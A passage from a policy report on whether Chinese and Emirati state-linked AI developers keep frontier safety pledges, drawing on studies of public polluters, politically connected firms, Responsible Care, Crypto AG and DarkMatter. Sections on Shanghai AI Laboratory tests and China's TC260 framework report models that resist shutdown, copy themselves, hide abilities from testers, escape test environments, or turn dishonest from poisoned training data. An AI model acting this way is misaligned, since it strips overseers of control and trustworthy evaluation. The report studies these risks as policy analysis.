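The state may have contributed to Zhipu's caution. By early July, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that the founder, Tang Jie, then argued publicly that security comes from openness, not barriers. A month later, Zhipu delayed releasing its model's weights. The order of events suggests official influence but does not establish it, because the model's test results were reason enough for the delay and Washington was also considering rules for open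 models. Tang's remarks show that the head of a state-backed developer can publicly argue against a policy Beijing is considering.

### Tests at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework in 2025 that resembles those of the American developers. Under it, developers consider where a model will operate, who might misuse it and what it can do. A yellow line serves as an early warning and a red line marks intolerable risk. In the green zone, below the yellow line, developers may release a model normally. In the yellow zone, between the two lines, they should strengthen its safeguards and control access. Above the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both. In July 2025 the laboratory applied the framework to existing models and placed all of them in the green or yellow zone.

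Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the tests in February. Version 1.5 covers 13 models, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones, and none of the laboratory's own. The tests have models attack practice targets, try to change opinions in conversation, and copy themselves to other machines under threat of being shut down. The main results were:

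- **Hacking:** models quickly solved easy and moderate challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They often gave up or got stuck after an error.
- **Persuasion:** newer reasoning models were much better at shifting opinions than earlier ones. A training method cut the shift by up to 62% in the models on the receiving end.
- **Deception:** flawed material making up just 1–5% of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated areas.
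- **Self-modifying agents:** agents that added to their own memory and tools picked up unsafe habits, and reminding them about safety gave only superficial protection.

The hacking result quickly became outdated, because the laboratory tested Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and six months later GLM-5.3 was one of the strongest hacking models in the world. The update also included no new tests for biological and chemical weapons, although the first report could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone for those risks.

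No developer is known to have delayed or withheld a model because of these tests. The laboratory has no authority over other companies' releases, and in version 1.5 it offers technical fixes for the risks it measures. Its tests are useful because they compare Chinese and American models by name, which few developers do with their rivals' models. As a commitment, though, the framework has the same weakness as G42's, because no outside party has to act when a model crosses a line. On 12 August 2026 Concordia AI announced that several models had crossed a key threshold on its separate risk monitor. Two days later Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3, but it gave findings about its own model as the reason.

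### What the government says it wants

China's official statements on severe AI risks have become more explicit each year. In 2024 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote in the first version of a national safety framework that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added a principle of preventing loss of control. In May 2026 Chinese regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and in July Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

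TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments into real systems. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may lose control of the speed and direction of its development. It also states more plainly than most published company frameworks that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that developers cannot then repair every copy.

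The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 makes innovation and development the first priority. Its risk levels depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads, so a dangerous ability is only one factor. Companies helped write the framework under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is not mandatory, but a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) said regulators may use it as a benchmark.

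It is also unclear how closely Chinese leaders' use of "control" matches that of Western safety researchers. DigiChina's *Forum* noted that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. It doubted that this showed concern about models pursuing goals of their own, since the official vocabulary can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the party's focus on risky information content as "unwavering" even as its list of other risks grew. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in September about the danger that American models pose to Chinese infrastructure, and a security chief who fears foreign AI may want his own country's developers to go faster.

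### Does state direction make promises more credible?

The argument that Chinese developers' safety commitments are credible rests on the state's power to enforce them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government can certainly stop companies from releasing weights, by legal means or otherwise. It could also stop all of them at once. A Chinese developer under a general order would not have to worry, as Anthropic did, about domestic rivals carrying on without it, although American rivals would still be ahead. The state also has good access to companies' staff and data centres, so a company that broke the order would probably be caught and punished.

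However, the state has not yet adopted a pause pledge or a binding capability threshold for frontier models. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added AI but created no new binding obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Chinese officials had raised AI safety for discussion but had not made up their minds about it. Until they do, their ability to enforce a threshold is little evidence of whether Zhipu will keep the promise it made in Seoul.

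The record better fits the view that companies respond mainly to what the state wants. Zhipu has failed for almost two years to keep a promise to foreign governments, with no known penalty at home. No company would delay that long in registering a chatbot with the Chinese authorities. Webster infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they allowed all three. He expects them to step in only when the dangers they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. China's best models trail America's by perhaps six months, so officials may also think they can wait to see what goes wrong in America first.

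If the state does set limits, they may differ from a pause pledge. Cheung and Wang describe growing support for a tiered system, in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. One Chinese scholar would ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. These proposals could do a lot to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, but they would not necessarily stop anyone from building such models. Cheung and Wang add that possessing the weights lets government and military users run models offline on classified data, so the state has its own reason to want powerful models built.

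MiniMax said that its new flagship model, M4, could break modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness and had attacked the company's own infrastructure in testing. According to Ma, MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version and will supply them separately to a few "compliant domestic research institutions". MiniMax has not named these institutions. Withholding the abilities from the public is a sensible precaution against malicious users, but the Seoul commitments make no exception for approved institutions if the developer can't bring the risk below its threshold.

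## Statistical studies of state-owned, politically connected and self-regulating firms

The Seoul signatories include one dual-hatted developer, G42, and one clearly state-owned developer, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). Two organisations are far too few to show what difference state ownership or a chairman's other job usually makes. Researchers who study older industries can compare thousands of plants using years of records on inspections, deaths and leaks, but their findings apply to AI developers only by analogy. The closest analogy is with Chinese companies that former officials helped to run.

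### Public and private polluters

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, asked whether American public bodies obey environmental law as well as private companies do, and expected that they would not. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to fund it. A regulator can threaten to close a private firm but could not realistically close the US Navy, and a fine on a city waterworks is paid by the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect. Public bodies also have allies in government. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of agency and court rulings over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation.

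Konisky and Teodoro chose services that both the public and private sectors provide, so that the facilities would be comparable. Their sample had 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. About 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities were public. The comparison adjusts for size, past violations, regulators' earlier actions, local poverty and several other factors.

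| Outcome | Public facilities, compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | About 9% more often | Yes |
| Being a high-priority air violator | About 20% more often | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water properly or report the results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
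| A fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

These differences are modest. In an average year about 5% of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators, so "20% more often" means roughly one extra violator in every hundred facilities. The largest gap is in testing and reporting, which depends more on management than on how dirty the local river is. Failing to test and report is also the violation most like TII's failure to publish a framework on time.

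The evidence that regulators go easy on public bodies is weaker, because two of the three differences in punishment could easily be due to chance. Even the clear difference might not change much. In the condition p × q × S ≥ G, q is the chance of punishment after detection. Reducing it by a fifth would lower the expected loss in the starting case from 30 to 24, which still exceeds the gain of 20, so the promise would hold. The theory of soft budgets predicts that public bodies ignore the fines they receive, but the figures show only that regulators fine them less often.

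When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air analysis to every kind of large polluter, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer significant. A 2008 study by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that public and private water systems comply about equally well. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its analysis does show several differences between them, and that its results broadly agree with their own, allowing for the different methods.

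A bigger problem for the analogy is that "public" here mostly means local. Local bodies owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities. Unlike a town that can't afford a new treatment works, Abu Dhabi could easily pay for TII to test its models. So one of the two explanations for public violations, the difficulty of raising money, hardly applies to TII. The other, that officials are reluctant to punish fellow officials, probably applies more strongly in Abu Dhabi than in an American town.

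### Reactors under new owners

Even if public ownership weakens compliance, private owners under commercial pressure might comply even less. American policymakers worried about this when states opened their electricity markets to competition and about half of the country's commercial reactors were sold. The sellers were price-regulated utilities, and the buyers were independent companies that had to compete. Most of the sellers already had private shareholders, despite the name "public utilities", so the sales are a better test of commercial pressure than of state ownership.

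*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the change in safety at reactors sold to new owners with the change at other reactors over the same years, so that industry-wide improvements don't count as effects of the sales. Safety improved at the sold reactors. In a summary for LSE (2014), Hausman lists fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for staff. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

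These findings may also be too favourable. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examined the figures for unplanned emergency shutdowns, corrected what it describes as problems of method and data, and found a much smaller effect. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was statistically insignificant. The sales also put more reactors under a few large operators, as Davis and Wolfram point out in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*. The three largest came to control over a third of US nuclear capacity. An operator with a dozen reactors may run each one better simply because it has more experience.

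It is doubtful that the sales made reactors much safer, though there is no good sign that they made them more dangerous, which counts against the simple view that competition always erodes safety. But a reactor earns money only while it runs, and a malfunction can shut it down, so its owner has a commercial reason to prevent malfunctions. An AI developer has a similar reason to protect its model's weights from theft, but not to keep a pledge to pause, because pausing stops revenue.

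All of these reactors also had the same federal regulator before and after the sales, and its work seems to affect safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that a reactor whose operating licence took 1% longer to review later had about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events a month. The paper takes this as a sign that separating the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation made plants safer. The result holds under many statistical controls, though owners whose reviews took longer might also have been more careful.

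*Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that American nuclear plants far from a regional regulatory office tend to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's scores in emergency training, but only by 0.3 percentage points. If distance affects inspections within one country and one agency, it would probably be a larger problem for American or European evaluators who had to travel to Abu Dhabi.

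### Former officials in Chinese companies

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) uses data from 2008 to 2013 on 276 companies listed on China's stock markets, all in dangerous industries such as coal mining, chemicals, metals and construction. The sample has 1,475 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year) and 1,332 deaths at work. Fisman and Wang collected the data on deaths from company reports and government records, and used newspapers to fill the gaps.

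A company counted as connected if its chairman, vice-chairman, chief executive or a deputy chief executive had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank. Over 90% of the connected executives came from city government. About 130 of the firm-years were connected.

| Companies compared | Deaths per 1,000 employees a year, with a connection | Without one |
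|---|---|---|
| All companies | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Only companies that gained or lost a connected executive | 0.099 | 0.039 |

The first row is not a fair comparison, because the connected companies were much larger, with about 63,000 employees on average against 9,000 for the others, and might also have had more dangerous work. The second row avoids much of this problem. For example, a mining company might have a former vice-mayor as chairman until 2010 and no such executive afterwards. Its mines and province stay the same, so the nature of its work is a less likely explanation for any fall in deaths after he leaves. Companies in this smaller group of 325 firm-years had about 22,000 employees whether or not they were connected at the time.

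After further adjustments, connected companies had about three times the death rate of unconnected ones in the full sample, and a little over twice the rate in the smaller group. Comparing each company only with itself gave a similar result. An earlier draft, *The mortality cost of political connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2013), put the ratio at five, so the exact size of the effect depends on choices about the data.

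The most likely explanation is that local inspectors left these companies alone. In years without a fatal accident, newspapers reported a major safety violation at 4.6% of the unconnected companies in the smaller group and at none of the connected ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, and journalists may have been reluctant to write about connected companies. But connected companies were also fined for pollution in only 7% of firm-years, compared with 17% for the rest.

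This protection seems to have ended when workers died. In years with deaths, the press reported violations at about 16% of companies, whether connected or not. Over the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, the shares of connected companies fell almost 9 percentage points further than those of other companies. Connected executives often left, but in 19 of the 26 cases in which a company lost its connection after a fatal year, the executive took another senior business post.

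Former politicians were not assigned to companies at random, and Fisman and Wang call their evidence suggestive. Investors were more alarmed by accidents at connected companies than at others. They should have been less alarmed if companies hired former politicians because they were planning dangerous work and expected trouble. Connected companies were also more profitable, which makes bad management a less likely explanation. They were probably better at hiding deaths, which would make the true gap in deaths larger. The pattern also holds for accidents with three or more deaths, which are harder to conceal.

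### When inspectors' careers depend on safety

Some Chinese provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred local officials from promotion unless their area met its target for workplace deaths. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study period, the average death rate afterwards was 86% lower at politically connected companies and 30% lower at other companies. Deaths were falling across the whole sample, and provinces with more coal mining were more likely to adopt the rules. But a general decline would not explain why the death rate fell so much more at connected companies, and the difference remained when Fisman and Wang allowed for separate trends in each province.

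They explain it with a simple model. An official decides whether to audit a company, and the company decides whether to skip its safety spending. Let a be the cost to the official of an audit, including any trouble from powerful people, and D the damage that a fatal accident would do to the official's career. A company that skips safety has a chance h of a fatal accident in each of two periods. After an accident it has to comply, so the chance of an accident over both periods is

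h + (1 − h)h = h(2 − h).

If r is the probability that the company skips safety, the official expects to lose r × h(2 − h) × D by not auditing. The official is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when this equals a, which gives

r = a ÷ [h(2 − h)D].

As an invented example, take h = 0.1 and D = 100, so that h(2 − h)D = 19. If an ordinary company costs the official 5 to audit, it skips safety 26% of the time. If a connected company costs 25, the official never audits it, and it always skips safety. Now suppose a promotion rule doubles D to 200. The rule makes more difference at the connected company, which then skips safety 66% of the time instead of always, than at the ordinary one, which skips it 13% of the time instead of 26%.

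The model also predicts that connections should lose their value once the rules are in force, but companies kept hiring former officials, and connected companies continued to earn more. Connected companies' pollution fines became rarer after the safety rules arrived, so Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies began using their influence for other purposes. If an outside enforcer checked only G42's biological tests, the company might similarly comply there but not elsewhere.

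China had already set up a separate national agency for workplace safety in 2001, but the agency left most enforcement to local boards, which depended on officials whom Beijing rewarded for economic growth. Formally separating a regulator from the industry is therefore not enough if its inspectors' careers depend on something other than safety. A promotion rule for whoever inspects G42 would be convincing only if it came from someone senior to Sheikh Tahnoon.

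The Chinese executives were former officials, mostly from city governments, while he is a serving national security adviser. He would presumably be harder to audit than they were, but he may also have to answer for a disaster, which would give him a reason for caution that they may have lacked.

### Ownership, size and China's coal mines

China's large state-owned coal mines have long had fewer deaths per tonne of coal than its small township and village mines, which counts against the view that state ownership makes companies careless. The large mines had engineers, ventilation and machinery that village mines could not afford, and the central government could monitor a few large mines more easily than thousands of small ones.

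Part of the difference also comes from measuring deaths per tonne rather than per worker. Suppose one miner in every thousand dies each year at both kinds of mine. A mechanised state mine where each worker digs 1,500 tonnes a year would have 0.7 deaths per million tonnes, compared with 3.3 at a village mine where each worker digs 300 tonnes. The state mine would look five times safer, though its miners face the same risk. Deaths per worker are a better guide to how well a mine protects its miners.

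Fisman and Wang measured deaths per worker, controlling for sales and for how much capital each company used. The size of the state's shareholding had no clear relationship with this death rate, although companies with larger state holdings were more likely to have at least one death in a year. The effect of political connections appeared whether or not the analysis controlled for state ownership. In these companies, then, a manager's personal tie to local government predicted danger better than the state's shareholding did. This supports judging G42 by its chairman's post as well as by who owns it.

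The sample contains only listed companies, so it can't settle how state mines compare with village mines. Fisman and Wang also trust their figures for coal the least. The gap between connected and unconnected companies was smaller in coal than in the other industries where connected companies did worse, possibly because deaths are easier to hide at remote mines. State mines can also receive local favours. Fisman and Wang describe related research by Jia and Nie on collusion between state-owned coal mines and local governments.

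Some evidence points the other way. Politicians may care more about workers and less about profit than businesspeople do, and Fisman and Wang cite work on Chinese private firms by Dong and colleagues that supports this view. But Dong and colleagues looked at employee benefits, which workers notice immediately, whereas skimping on ventilation or training may go unnoticed for years.

G42 resembles a large state mine more than a village mine. It can afford secure data centres, safety staff and expensive tests, and the comparison with village mines suggests that such resources make a big difference. If G42 fails to keep its commitments, a lack of resources is unlikely to be the reason.

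### Chemical companies that regulated themselves

The chemical industry's self-regulation is a precedent for corporate AI developers. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. In October 1989 its American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examined whether the programme reduced pollution.

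Responsible Care looked a lot like today's safety frameworks. It had ten principles and over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year and their chief executives signed the results, but no outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

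King and Lenox could test the programme because American law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used reports from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so they gave each one a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ the number of pounds that triggers emergency action after a spill.

The trigger is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's weighted emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

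Companies were more likely to belong to the programme if they were large, well known or more polluting than similar companies. After it began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but this test is weak because membership grew only from 130 to 160 and few companies joined or left. They concluded that the programme showed no sign of a benefit, and were more cautious about claiming that it did harm. Members may also have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly.

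Companies that join the programme may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their emissions. In a later study of 3,278 plants, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used better statistical methods designed for this problem and still found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme.

On accidents, though, Responsible Care may have worked. Across 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, the estimated reduction was 2.99 accidents a year per 100 participating plants under one method and 0.66 under another. A plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Voluntary promises may be easier to believe when breaking them would hurt the company itself. This is another reason to trust an AI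 developer's promises to protect its model weights more than its promises to withhold a profitable model.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, whose operators also set up a body to inspect one another. That body was backed by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the body's historian, Joseph Rees, called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The body twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people with no stake in the industry who can find out what a company is doing. The chemical industry eventually followed part of this advice by requiring every participant in Responsible Care to obtain independent certification from 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

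### What carries over to AI developers

These studies all rely on harms that happen often. Frontier commitments are about disasters that may never happen, so researchers can't wait for enough of them to compare developers. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% at a corporate developer and 3% at a dual-hatted one, the same ratio that Fisman and Wang found for deaths. The first would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe (0.99¹⁰), and the second about 74% (0.97¹⁰). Both would probably have a clean record, and nobody could tell from it that one was three times as dangerous.

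The Chinese companies lost their protection only after workers had died. After an accident at a chemical works, the authorities can still punish the company and prevent the next one, but a state that becomes strict only after an AI catastrophe is too late to enforce a pause pledge, which is meant to prevent the first.

The law is also different. Konisky and Teodoro could count violations because Congress and the regulators had defined them and inspectors had recorded them. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so a count of breaches would be lowest at the companies with the vaguest promises. Responsible Care is a better comparison because its members also set their own targets. King and Lenox could judge it only by ignoring those targets and using figures that the law required every company to report. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries,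 and at present it would be impossible for AI.

The findings about inspectors apply to AI developers better than the findings about accidents do, because they concern how officials treat powerful people, which probably doesn't depend much on the technology. The size of the effect can't be applied to AI developers, so the fact that connected Chinese companies had two or three times the death rate of unconnected ones is no reason to think that G42 is two or three times more likely than OpenAI to break a promise.

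Researchers could still count smaller problems, such as late or missing test reports, refusals to admit outside evaluators, and models that escape from test environments. These are common enough to compare across developers, and outsiders can see some of them. Public water utilities did worst, relative to private ones, on testing and reporting. If state-linked developers have the same weakness, it should appear in their paperwork long before any of them has a dangerous model.

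## Security-linked companies that asked outsiders to trust them

Companies with ties to security services have often asked outsiders to trust them, and some of their assurances can now be checked against the facts. Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments, DarkMatter wanted to vouch for websites, and Huawei supplied equipment for phone networks. These cases are only analogies for a safety commitment from an AI developer such as G42, because a cipher machine does roughly what its designers intended, whereas an honest AI developer can be wrong about what its own model can do. The cases therefore help in judging whether a company told the truth and whether outsiders could find out, but much less in judging whether it understood the danger.

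### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, founded Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. Its machines scrambled messages so that only someone with the right key could read them. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, reports that more than sixty countries bought the machines. Many governments did not want to buy their ciphers from a superpower, and a company in neutral Switzerland looked like a safe choice.

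DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) describes a secret agreement that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed in Munich in 1970 to run Crypto AG together. They bought the company for $5.75 million through intermediaries, who hid the new owners from customers and most employees. The Americans then influenced whom the company hired, how it designed its machines and where it sold them.

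Some of the rigging took place before the purchase. Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair* reports that the company's first Swiss-made machine was too good for American intelligence, which arranged for some customers to get a manual whose instructions produced codes that were easy to crack.

With later, electronic machines, the agencies weakened the mathematics. A simple cipher shows how this could work. The machine turns each letter of a message into a number m and adds a number k from a long stream that looks random, to give the coded letter c = m + k. If the stream secretly repeats after a short interval, two stretches of text will use the same values of k, and an eavesdropper can subtract one from the other:

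c₁ − c₂ = (m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂.

The key has disappeared, leaving a mixture of two ordinary texts that a skilled analyst can often separate. The real machines were more complicated, but buyers could similarly take one apart and study its output, which looked random, without noticing the weakness.

The CIA used Crypto AG's machines to follow Egypt's negotiating strategy at the 1978 Camp David peace talks and to read more than 19,000 messages from the Iran–Iraq war. The United States also passed Argentine messages to Britain during the 1982 Falklands War. Argentina became suspicious and complained, but a company representative persuaded Argentine officials that their main machines were still secure, and they kept buying them. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, and held him for nine months. Bühler knew nothing about the real owners, but after his release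 he discussed his suspicions publicly. The BND soon sold its share to the CIA, which owned the company until 2018.

Proof came in February 2020, when *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) published details from the CIA's classified history of the Crypto AG operation. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) noted that specialists had long known about the rigging and that only the documents were new. Customers therefore had good reasons to leave for at least 25 years before the proof appeared, but many stayed.

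The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee spent nine months investigating what the Swiss authorities had known about Crypto AG. According to the committee's summary, translated in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the company's secret owners since 1993. It used this knowledge to decrypt foreign communications and did not inform the responsible minister. Swissinfo reports that the service later worked with the Americans to collect information abroad.

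This is a discouraging precedent for relying on a company's home government. The Swiss service had detected the deception but was very unlikely to act against the company, because the service also benefited from the deception. If G42 supplied a dangerous model to the Emirati security services, the officials best placed to know about it would probably be the ones using the model.

The analogy is also weaker because Crypto AG's business depended on hiding its owners, while Sheikh Tahnoon holds both of his posts openly. Anyone who deals with G42 can take that into account.

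### DarkMatter's request to Mozilla

In December 2017, the Emirati cybersecurity company DarkMatter asked Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to trust it as a certificate authority. Faisal Al Bannai, who now oversees the Technology Innovation Institute, founded and owned DarkMatter.

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate confirming that the site belongs to the bank. Firefox accepts certificates from any authority on Mozilla's list, and each authority can issue one for almost any website. One dishonest authority could therefore give a spy a false certificate for a bank or an email service. If the spy also controlled part of the network, he could use the certificate to read traffic that the user thought was private. EFF, an American digital rights group, opposed DarkMatter's request to join the list and pointed out that Linux uses the list too (EFF,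 2019). DarkMatter could already issue certificates under another authority's name, but joining the list would have removed that authority's supervision.

In January 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence staff in Abu Dhabi had hacked the phones of activists and others for the UAE under Project Raven, and that DarkMatter had taken over the project in 2016. Wayne Thayer, who ran Mozilla's certificate programme, then opened a public discussion of whether Mozilla should trust the company, titled *DarkMatter Concerns* (Thayer, 2019). He said he knew of no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate.

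Scott Rea, a senior vice president at DarkMatter, replied the next day. He wrote that the company had "never, nor will we ever, operate or manage non-defensive cyber activities". He also said the company published all its web certificates in public logs, where anyone could look for false ones. DarkMatter's chief executive followed with a letter. Jonathan Rudenberg, a participant in the discussion, noticed that the chief executive had called the press reports misleading without directly denying them, and that "defensive" has no standard meaning.

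The published certificates did help outsiders find a fault, though a dull one. Seven minutes after Thayer opened the discussion, Corey Bonnell posted an analysis of 23 DarkMatter certificates. Industry rules required each serial number to contain at least 64 random bits, and in all 23 the first bit was zero. If that bit had been random, the chance of this would have been

1 ÷ 2²³, or about 1 in 8.4 million.

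DarkMatter's software discarded every certificate serial number whose first bit was a one, which left 63 random bits instead of the required 64. The company first insisted that this met the rules, then agreed to replace the certificates. The fault was innocent and common, and Google and Apple had it too. But DarkMatter had by then passed two annual audits that missed the fault, even though an outsider could find it in public data.

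### Why Mozilla refused without proof

Thayer decided against DarkMatter on 9 July 2019. He set aside the serial numbers and relied on four articles about spying, which reputable outlets had published independently over several years. DarkMatter was by then moving its certificate business to an affiliate, DigitalTrust. It argued that this business was separate from its security business, but Al Bannai controlled both. Thayer wrote that this structure "does not assure me that these companies have the ability to operate independently". DigitalTrust's angry reply to the decision reproduces his reasons in full.

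Kathleen Wilson, a colleague who agreed with him, compared Mozilla to someone guaranteeing another person's large loan, who should be very sure of the borrower because there is almost no way to recover the money later. She was thinking of CNNIC, a Chinese state certificate authority that Mozilla accepted in 2009 after the authority promised not to issue false certificates. In 2015 an organisation that CNNIC had authorised issued false certificates for several of Google's websites, and browser makers stopped trusting CNNIC. Wilson thought Mozilla could have avoided this by taking the early doubts about CNNIC more seriously.

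Her comparison can be put as a rule. Let P be the chance that an authority will abuse its position, L the harm if it does, and B the benefit of accepting an honest one. It is better to refuse when

P × L > (1 − P) × B.

If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, Mozilla should refuse whenever P, the probability of harm, is above 1%. No court could convict on such weak evidence, but Mozilla was deciding whether to expose Firefox users to a risk, and its policy since the previous year had been to consider only the risk. The benefit was small in any case, because Emirati websites could get certificates elsewhere.

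DigitalTrust replied that a media allegation had outweighed 508 audit controls, which it said it had met for three years running. It also alleged an anti-UAE bias. Its strongest point was its demand that Mozilla apply the same standard to every authority that works closely with a government. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which Mozilla trusts, have had large contracts with the US government, as another participant in the discussion noted. Even DigiCert, the American company responsible for supervising DarkMatter's existing certificates, said it would not revoke them on allegations alone, but would if a browser maker formally asked.

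DarkMatter's side then appealed in Digital Trust's *Appeal to Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors* (2019), which alleged a conflict of interest because more than 90% of Mozilla's income came from search engine companies that had their own stake in the certificate business. Rescorla rejected the appeal on behalf of Mozilla's technical leaders in February 2020, in *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal*. He called the link between Google's interests and Thayer's decision "tenuous at best" and described audits as "a floor, not a ceiling".

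As a compromise, Mozilla offered to let DigitalTrust supply certificates under an established authority, provided that authority kept the cryptographic keys and checked who owned each website. DigitalTrust could then have served its customers without anyone having to rely on its assurances. The nearest equivalent for G42 would be to let an outside company hold the weights of a dangerous model and approve each use of it. Microsoft has the technical ability to do this, but it is also a shareholder in G42 and its business partner.

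### What DarkMatter's managers later admitted

In September 2021 three former managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, avoided trial in the United States by admitting under oath that they had helped to break into devices and accounts for Emirati government agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). They did this from January 2016 until 2018 or 2019 at an Emirati company that the agreement calls "U.A.E. CO". Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* reports that they also paid a total of $1.685 million.

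The U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) identifies the company as DarkMatter. It describes a group there whose main job was hacking, which gave the UAE access to data from thousands of targets worldwide. Baier settled the State Department's separate civil case without admitting or denying the allegations, but the letter draws mainly on facts he had already admitted under oath.

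If the managers' account is right, Rea's assurance was false when he gave it, whether or not he knew. DarkMatter itself admitted nothing, and neither document charges Al Bannai. No one has shown that the company misused a certificate, so Mozilla may have guarded against a harm that would never have happened. But waiting for proof of the hacking would have taken more than two years.

The agreement also shows how an earlier promise stopped covering the UAE's hacking programme. Until early 2016 an American company, CyberPoint, worked on Project Raven under US export licences. The last of the agreements behind these licences prohibited its parties, including the UAE government, from targeting Americans. The UAE then moved the work to DarkMatter, which had no such licence. The new team used the same building, terminals and computer systems. Similarly, G42's Chinese investments later moved to another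 firm that Tahnoon oversees.

DarkMatter may still have to answer in court. In August 2025, a federal judge in Oregon allowed a lawsuit by Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, to continue (Immergut, 2025, *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*). Alhathloul alleges that DarkMatter and the three managers hacked her iPhone, and that this helped lead to her arrest in the UAE and torture in Saudi Arabia. The allegations are unproven, but the judge had to assume they were true at that stage. She found enough of a connection to the United States because Alhathloul was visiting the country during some of the alleged spying and the hackers allegedly used American tools and services. An American court might similarly have jurisdiction over a foreign AI developer that harmed people or computers in the United States.

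### Huawei's inspection centre

Huawei accepted much closer inspection than Crypto AG or DarkMatter did, and its tie to the security services is less certain. Its founder is a former army engineer, and Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work, but Huawei has always denied spying for the state.

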